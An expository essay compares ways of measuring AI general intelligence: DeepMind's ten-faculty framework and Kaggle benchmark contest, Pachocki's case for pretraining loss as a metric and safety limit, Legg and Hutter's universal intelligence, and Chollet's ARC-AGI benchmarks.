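Burnell and colleagues want to know how close AI systems are to matching people across the important aspects of cognition. They begin with eight basic faculties. Perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning have their everyday meanings. Generation means producing speech, text or actions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic ones together.

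This list is based on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, as well as correlations among test scores. For example, some patients can no longer learn facts but can still learn new skills, which suggests that these are separate kinds of learning.

DeepMind proposes to evaluate a system in three stages:

1. Give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Developers should not have access to the questions, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
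2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate only with hypothetical systems. They think a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. They write that a system below the median on any faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses".

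Few people would meet that second standard. Half the people in the sample score above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer do so on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the proportion would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one person in a thousand. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly as individual mental tests do in people, and the scores followed normal distributions, it would be one in eleven. Ten out of eleven people would then have "significant cognitive weaknesses" under the rule applied to machines. A fairer comparison would also report how many people score as evenly across the faculties as the system does.

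### The contest for missing tests

DeepMind's list showed that some faculties had few good tests. In Burnell and Kelly (2026), *Measuring progress toward AGI*, DeepMind announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to fill the five largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to design a benchmark and try it on leading models. Prizes totaled $200,000, half for the two best entries in each category and half for four grand prizes.

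One of the winners in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple games by two entrants. zxsimon explains how they work in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes halfway through. In one of these games, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

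In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures are effective against which, and the pattern may reverse during the game. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing alternatives until about the thirteenth, when the reversal made that match useless. These failures look a lot like poor planning and inflexibility, the weaknesses the games were meant to expose.

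The human baseline was much weaker than the one in DeepMind's protocol, since zxsimon had only five people play, all of whom found the battle games easy. zxsimon acknowledges that a model may play better or worse depending on the wording of the instructions, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that skill at these games carries over to useful work. Decades of research connect human test scores with success at work, but very little such research exists for language models.

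The results, due on June 1, also caused an argument. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that users of the forum Hacker News accused another grand prize winner of submitting work that an AI had written. The article is an opinion piece reporting commenters' impressions, so it is weak evidence about how the entry was written. It is even weaker evidence about whether the benchmark measures what it should. Checking that would require testing people and models.

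In November 2026 DeepMind released another benchmark on Kaggle. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes its 544 simple questions, such as listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. They cover 20 "foundational capabilities" rather than the ten faculties. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.6% when they had to answer four related questions correctly on repeated attempts. As the framework advises, most of the questions are private and the benchmark checks whether a model consistently gives the right answer, but it doesn't supply the ten-part profile DeepMind proposed in March.

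### Whether models' abilities divide in the same way

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their tests check whether AI systems have the narrow abilities that people have. Using the same tasks is not enough to establish this, because a task can measure one thing in a person and another in a model.

Repeating a list of words tests a person's memory because the examiner reads the words aloud and the person can't look back at them. A model that receives the list as text still has it in its input while writing the answer, so the task may be closer to copying. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed but leave it out of their ten faculties, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. In the CHC-based framework, speed counts for 10% of the AGI Score, so OpenAI could raise GPT-5's score by running the same model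 on faster chips.

GPT-5's scores also suggest that the human categories may not fit. On speed, it scored three points, for reading, writing and arithmetic, and none on the other seven tests, several of which involved images or sound. In working memory, it got both points for text, neither of the two for sound and one of the four for images. The type of input seems to matter at least as much as the ability being tested. This is only suggestive, because scores from two models can't show which abilities vary together.

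To find out whether the scores fall into the ten groups, researchers would need to give the whole set of tests to many models. The studies in the previous section don't answer this. Zhu found no sign of separate broad abilities, but the benchmarks in that study were not designed to cover ten domains.

The two proposals also divide human abilities differently, although both draw on the study of the human mind:

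| | *A Definition of AGI* | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three of the ten domains | One faculty, with learning as another |
| Mathematics | One domain | No faculty of its own |
| Speed | One domain | Measured separately |
| Planning | 1% of the total | Part of executive functions |
| Social understanding | 2% for inferring what others think, plus parts of other domains | One faculty |
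| Controlling a body | Left out | Part of generation |

The most important difference concerns memory. Burnell and colleagues think that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory reflects the human brain and may not apply to AI. They prefer to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They also evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, so a model that keeps good notes could do well on memory. They admit that a person would then, oddly, become more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and that a system with web access could pass a history test without remembering any history. At a minimum, they require that the people it is compared with have the same tools.

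Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities will probably turn out to be irrelevant to AI and that AI has abilities people lack, such as language models' ability to take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They respond that the list is a practical starting point and concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it.

That is a good answer if the list is only a checklist. Someone who wants to know whether an AI can do what people do can go through human abilities one by one, and it doesn't matter whether those abilities form the same groups inside the machine. But then a high score for reasoning only shows that the model can do the reasoning tasks in the test and others much like them. Psychologists can predict how a person will do on reasoning tasks that person hasn't tried, because they know that people who do well on some reasoning tasks tend to do well on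 others. Nobody has yet shown this pattern in models, although Boring's rule about animal tests would require it.

### Whose general intelligence?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, disputes the idea that science can supply a neutral definition of AGI. It argues that definitions of AGI rest on conflicting values, and that researchers often present choices about values as technical ones.

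*A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Its sample questions cover the president of the United States, the Congress of Vienna and the American civil rights movement. A well-educated adult in Jakarta may have studied none of these but know a great deal of other history. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and more for working memory with sounds, but nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. DeepMind's broader sample of adults avoids some of these problems, but it still excludes everyone who left school early.

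*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) describes, among other problems, an "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to share a goal because they use the same word for different things. The two borrowed definitions can add to this illusion because both sound like settled findings of psychology, even though they favour different models. A model with excellent social skills and slow responses would do better on DeepMind's list, and a fast one that was good at mathematics would do better on the other. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly do not try to measure. They point out that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

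Both teams are open about most of their choices, which answers part of the criticism. A reader who thinks mathematics deserves less than 10% can change the weight and easily recalculate the score from the published domain scores. Readers can't do this with a launch post that only calls a model smarter.

### What borrowing adds

The best reason to borrow from psychology is that it can lead people to test things that models are bad at. Developers and index-makers usually choose from existing benchmarks, many of which cover mathematics, programming and science. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index checks whether a model remembers what a user told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues included such tasks because CHC theory includes long-term memory, and found that GPT-5 scored zero on them. DeepMind also started from a list of abilities, noticed that few good tests of attention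 or metacognition existed, and paid people to make some.

Breadth also matters statistically, because a general factor depends on which tests are analyzed. A list from outside AI makes it harder to fill the whole battery with tasks that models happen to do well, though it can't guarantee a fair mix.

The comparison with people is just as valuable. DeepMind's protocol would supply a human baseline for each faculty, which Astra's score on office workflows lacked. An employer still could not decide from this comparison alone whether to buy the system, because researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to performance at work. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job.

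## Prediction error as a measure of intelligence

The scores in the previous sections all depend on someone choosing tasks for a model to do. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a measure that needs only a piece of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers compare their models by how well the models predict text they haven't seen.

OpenAI had tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI discussion of that model, quotes a joke from within the company that "a model is its monorepo loss", where monorepo loss is the model's prediction error on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI therefore had years of measurements before Pachocki publicly argued that they track intelligence.

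### From guesses to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make the right token more likely. This produces a base model, which later training turns into an assistant that can hold a conversation and solve problems. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

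*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss or simply loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token in the test text, and a lower value means better prediction.

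Suppose that a model gives the right token a probability of 90%, then 50%, then 10%. Its loss on those three tokens is

(0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.03

Raising the constant *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

The same probabilities determine how far the model can compress the text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) starts from the "surprisal" of a token, the number of bits needed to record it for someone who has the same model. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter takes two. Arithmetic coding compresses a long text to within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum. The sender transmits only the compressed code, and the receiver uses the model's predictions to recover every token.

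overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's essay. The last two columns here follow from the loss, if OpenAI used natural logarithms as Raschka does:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |

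GPT-3.5 would compress a million tokens of OpenAI's code to about 179 kilobytes, and the model with a prediction error of 0.76 would compress them to about 137 kilobytes. These sizes exclude the models themselves, which both sender and receiver need.

### Pachocki's case for the metric

Pachocki thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He writes that AI might seem from afar to be built like older software, with a different technique for each ability, but he thinks those techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from this much simpler process. He therefore sees progress in training compressors as key to understanding advances in AI.

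Measuring intelligence by prediction error is more plausible than it may sound. A model can predict a closing bracket from the rules of a programming language, but it can more easily predict the number that a test expects a function to return if it works out what the function does. Long before ChatGPT, some researchers, including Hutter, suggested that compression and intelligence are fundamentally the same.

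Loss also has practical advantages over benchmark scores. OpenAI measures it on code kept out of the training data, so a model can't do well by remembering the answers. No model is close to a loss of zero, and even a weak model gets an informative score, so one test can cover models from GPT-3.5 to those of 2026. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

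Pachocki also wants to use perplexity for safety. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until they understand their models' behaviour and can monitor it better. They would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Limits on computing power would be simpler, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, as a METR employee argued in support of perplexity in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

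### The fall in 2026

OpenAI published losses for 13 models, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

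The steeper line covers less than a year, and there is a fairly ordinary explanation for it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, starting with a model known as Spud in about March 2026. If so, the slow part of the chart is as unusual as the fast part. The average fall from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 was about 0.06 a year, between the two rates. gw doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's progress followed this course but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

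Epoch AI's benchmark-based capabilities index began to rise more than twice as fast in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but OpenAI's loss was hardly moving at the time. In 2026 the loss broke its trend while the index stayed on its own. Three METR researchers hypothesize that this gap might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

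The index covers the best models from any developer and the loss covers only OpenAI's, so the two needn't match exactly. But if both measure intelligence, the loss largely missed a big change in 2024, and the index has so far missed one in 2026.

### From loss to intelligence

A theorem links prediction to compression, but the link from compression to intelligence is much looser, as OpenAI's staff have sometimes acknowledged. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, one of them said that lower test loss "means greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", a claim that is hard to check because the gains it describes are intangible and mysterious.

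Boring would define intelligence, for now, as whatever low loss measures. Equal falls in loss would then be equal gains in intelligence. But people who follow the metric seldom treat it that way. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is at most 0.08 below that of the model that began producing major mathematics. GPT-4's loss was also 0.08 below GPT-3.5's. Such forecasts rest on the idea that small reductions in loss could mean larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lower limit. This can't be true if intelligence is simply low loss, because it requires a second scale for intelligence, which Pachocki doesn't define.

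The lower limit exists because some tokens are unpredictable. Nobody could be sure, for instance, what name a programmer will give a variable. One possible scale of intelligence counts each halving of the distance to the limit as an equal gain. The size of a gain is then the natural logarithm of the old distance divided by the new one, and it depends on where the limit is, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code:

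| Scale | Gain from 0.99 to 0.91 | Gain from 0.76 to 0.68 | Later gain divided by earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss itself | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Distance to a limit of 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| Distance to a limit of 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| Distance to a limit of 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 3.0 |

All four scales put the models in the same order, so the losses can't show which scale is right.

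Small reductions in average loss might matter a lot. Most tokens in a program are routine, but suppose that one in a thousand is hard to predict because getting it right depends on noticing a subtle bug. If a new model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by only 0.0039. If it instead goes from 90% to 91% on half of all the tokens, which might just mean better guesses at punctuation, its loss falls by 0.0055. The average loss alone therefore can't show whether a small fall came from a valuable new skill or from almost nothing.

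This also makes it hard to predict which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Both can be right, since a developer may correctly expect a stronger model without expecting it to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI could associate a loss of 0.76 with mathematics only after a model had reached it, but anyone setting a safety limit needs to know which capabilities models would have beyond that limit.

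### What loss leaves out

The most serious objection is that models can become far more capable without any change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Progress in that time came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models. When OpenAI released GPT-5, about four months before GPT-5.2, it presented the model as a leap in intelligence.

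In Kaplan's post, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, both have a loss of about 0.904. The Rupture Brief reports that Anthropic's internal capability index scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. Lorica adds that o3, the next model in the series, scored 149 with roughly the same loss. Epoch AI's index gives similar scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

Loss also doesn't reflect how long a model thinks. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step does not reduce perplexity, yet the mathematics he associates with a loss of 0.76 probably depended on such reasoning. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which introduced a large batch of new results in October 2026, put the average computation per result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The same base model would presumably have proved much less if it had to answer immediately.

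Pachocki's word "harnessing" offers an answer, because on his account GPT-4o and o3 could be equally intelligent, with o3 using its intelligence much better. People sometimes talk about each other this way, as when a teacher calls a pupil bright but badly taught. But this account treats intelligence as a kind of potential, while OpenAI's launch posts use the word for performance. It also assumes that the base model already had the ability and that reinforcement learning only brought it out. The losses can't confirm that, because they would be the same if reinforcement learning had created the ability.

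Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base model, and fitted a formula of this form:

capability score = constant + *a* × loss + *b* × release date

The capability score is Epoch AI's index. The estimate of *b*, the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well, is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

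If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if a limit leaves developers with no other way to improve. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but it is based on only 19 models. The date term also includes the effect of anything else that changed over those 18 months. If developers got better at tuning models to the benchmarks in the index, for example, some of the 6.9 points would reflect that rather than broader ability.

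Kaplan worries that a limit would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the pause to find better ways of training models. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow a second limit on what finished models can do, but that limit would require tests of ability, and using perplexity was supposed to reduce the need for such tests.

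### Comparing losses between developers

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters of code:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 0.2 |

Both models compress the code equally well, but Model A looks better because Model B splits the code into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, gives this as one reason not to base a safety limit on perplexity. The problem could also affect OpenAI's chart, because the company switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. Some readers wondered whether OpenAI had corrected for the change. If it hadn't, the chart would probably understate the progress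 from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. The choice of text is harder to fix. Anthropic published its own loss curve with Kaplan's reply, but each company had measured its models on its own code, so the two curves don't show which company is ahead. A shared text would make the curves comparable as long as no developer trained on it, so an outside body would probably have to keep it private.

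Critics also questioned whether OpenAI's text was suitable. OpenAI itself says there isn't much of it, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Recent models also train more heavily on code, so they might improve on a test made of code without improving as much elsewhere. Ivanov's data somewhat reduce this concern, because losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly across the open-weight models, and the 52% barely depended on which kind of text Ivanov used. All 13 models were tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file would have raised every model's loss. This makes the differences between models more reliable than the individual values, despite the small test, but it doesn't make one company's code representative of anything else.

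With a limit in place, developers would also have a reason to make their losses look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be as capable as its developer wanted. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

O'Shei complains more broadly that no one can predict from perplexity what an AI agent will do when it gets access to real systems. That is true, but no one could predict it from a perfect measure of intelligence either.

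### Altman's logarithm

In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly data and computing power. Taken literally, this means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion adds as much as raising it from $1 million to $10 million.

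Altman's formula would supply the scale that Pachocki's essay lacks. Researchers usually describe the effect of more training with a scaling law of this form, where *R* stands for resources and *A* and *b* are positive constants:

loss = limit + *A* × *R*^(−*b*)

Subtracting the limit and taking logarithms gives

ln *R* = (ln *A* − ln(loss − limit)) / *b*

If intelligence equals ln *R*, it rises by the same amount each time the distance to the limit halves. The lower rows of the table of possible gains use this scale, on which later improvements count for more.

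As a definition, however, the formula makes intelligence a measure of spending. If one company wasted half its chips and another built an equally capable model without the waste, the first company's model would count as more intelligent. The scaling law also assumes that methods stay fixed, but they have improved a great deal.

Altman more likely meant that intelligence, measured in some other way, tends to rise with the logarithm of resources. Charts can make such a relationship look more favorable than it is. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against computing power on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount of computing power. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* attributes some of the excitement about o1 and o3 to people misreading charts like this one. A steadily rising line looks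 like a steady return, but each further gain requires several times as much computing power as the one before.

### Making the claims testable

To test Altman's claim, researchers would need an intelligence scale whose spacing was set without reference to resources. Epoch AI's index would not be enough by itself, because its spacing comes from the assumed shape of a curve, and stretching the scale could turn a logarithm into a square root. Researchers would also need a rule for combining data, training and thinking time into one measure of resources. They could then hold the methods fixed, fit a logarithm to the results from small budgets and check whether it predicted the results from larger ones better than other curves did.

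Pachocki's claim is easier to test, since OpenAI already has most of what it would need. It could take base models with different losses, give them the same later training and the same computing time per answer, and test them on tasks that nobody had in mind when training them. If loss tracks an underlying intelligence, it should predict those scores better than a model's size or release date does. Comparing base models with equal losses would be just as useful. If their scores on the new tasks differed widely after the same later training, loss would not capture something important about the base models.

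Pachocki has also named the next range to watch, 0.68 to 0.70. Before a model reaches that range, OpenAI could publish a list of tasks it expects such a model to complete and tasks it expects the model to still fail.

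## Benchmarks built from a stated definition

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence without having any test scores to explain. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a different definition along with a set of puzzles based on it. OpenAI, by contrast, had tracked loss for years before its chief scientist argued that loss measures intelligence. Nobody can tailor a definition to results that don't exist yet, but a test based on the definition may still measure much less than the definition covers.

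### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter took their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and made each part exact. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so the designer of an environment can set any task by deciding what earns a reward.

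In one of their examples, a player tosses two coins, guesses how many will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, a player who keeps guessing one will be right 32% of the time, while a player who notices the bias and switches to two will be right 64% of the time.

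Legg and Hutter add up an agent's expected rewards in every environment, counting simpler environments for more:

Υ(*π*) = sum of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), over all environments *μ* in *E*

The agent is *π*, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*, between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

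The limit on total reward addresses how much speed should count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want a setting in the formula that someone could adjust to favour either agent, so they used the limit, which lets the rewards in each environment determine how much speed matters there.

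The formula also provides a principled way to weight each test, which the makers of benchmark indices have to do by judgement. The weights still depend on the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. For any two languages, the difference in length never exceeds a fixed number of bits, but a 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

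Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. Ruling out a shorter program requires knowing whether it ever finishes running, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. Legg and Joel Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the definition is theoretical and can't be used directly on real agents.

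To approximate it, a researcher has to choose a sample of environments to stand in for all of them. One way is to generate programs from random bits, which makes short programs come up more often, and average an agent's results over the sample. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) discusses smaller sets of environments, such as games, and a different weighting called the Speed Prior, which also accounts for how long a program runs. The AGI Society lists another descendant, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents of very different speeds and abilities.

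### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter saw solving a difficult problem immediately as a sign of experience rather than intelligence. But their formula rewards success wherever it comes from. An agent that starts with the rules of a game built in will do at least as well as one that has to learn them.

Chollet made the learning itself the definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. He argued that a high level of skill is not enough, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. His full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training, but each task contributes roughly

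value of the task × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge, experience and difficulty are all measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information that the system encounters during training and has not yet absorbed, so a slow learner accumulates more of it. Difficulty is the share of the solution that the system would still have to work out if it started from its built-in knowledge and the best solution to its practice problems.

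Suppose that three systems reach the same skill, 0.8, at a new card game with a value of 1:

| | Difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a few practice games | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Learns from thousands of practice games | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has a strategy that its developer wrote | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 |

All three systems would tie on a leaderboard. By Chollet's definition, the first is four times as intelligent as the second at this task, and the third has hardly any intelligence because its developer did the learning for it.

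Chollet's formula also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it for a real system either. He offered it as a practical guide rather than "the one true" definition. He also rejected Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents, arguing that any measure has to name a range of tasks and that human tasks are the sensible choice. In his view, even people are specialists, good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

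### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The benchmark that accompanied Chollet's paper is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet wanted his ARC puzzles to control for prior knowledge and experience, the two quantities in the denominator of his formula. The puzzles contain no words or arrows and rely only on ideas that some psychologists believe people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so memorised answers or a huge training set shouldn't help much.

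| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions |
| Human results | 97% and 98% for two people | At least two people solved every task | At least two of ten people finished every game |
| Early AI scores | About 20%, in a 2020 contest | 0% to 1.3% | 0.1% to 0.5% |

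The human results for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the early AI scores for the second come from eWeek. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how scores rose on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2020 contest wrote a library of simple operations by hand and had a computer search through combinations of them. In 2024, a system that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test reached 53.5%. OpenAI's first reasoning models made a breakthrough late that year, but models that don't reason before answering were still doing badly in March 2026.

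ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop created to run the series, designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute-force search and require deeper reasoning. A puzzle took people about five minutes on average, up from 30 seconds. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model had scored 37.6%, and that software had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by making the model check and revise its answers. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the foundation's first grand prize by scoring 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

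Some of this progress may have come from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. In ARC-AGI's data, numbers stand for colours, and ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. The model's training data therefore probably included a lot of ARC data. A developer can go further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this affected both benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, but doesn't know how much it raised the scores.

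That was one reason ARC Prize changed the format for ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The first level is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and ARC Prize made the private ones harder and deliberately different so that practising on the public games would help less.

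ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 with the phrase "Humans score 100%", which reflects how it selected the games more than how well the typical tester played. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two finished every level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

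### Efficiency or success within a budget

For the first two versions, the score is the percentage of puzzles solved. ARC Prize accounts for efficiency separately, by limiting the hardware in its contests and plotting commercial models' scores against their cost. The result is success within a budget that covers computation during the test but not what the system learned beforehand.

Systems with similar scores on ARC-AGI-1 can rank very differently under Chollet's definition. The 2020 winner scored about 20% with operations that a person had chosen. CompressARC, a tiny program from 2025, also scored 20%, though on a different set of puzzles. It would rank far higher because it starts with random parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model that learned from only about a thousand puzzles, and argues that the benchmark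 is still unsaturated for anyone interested in learning from little data.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition because its score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. If that figure is 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If the model needs 100, it would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human figure to save money. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

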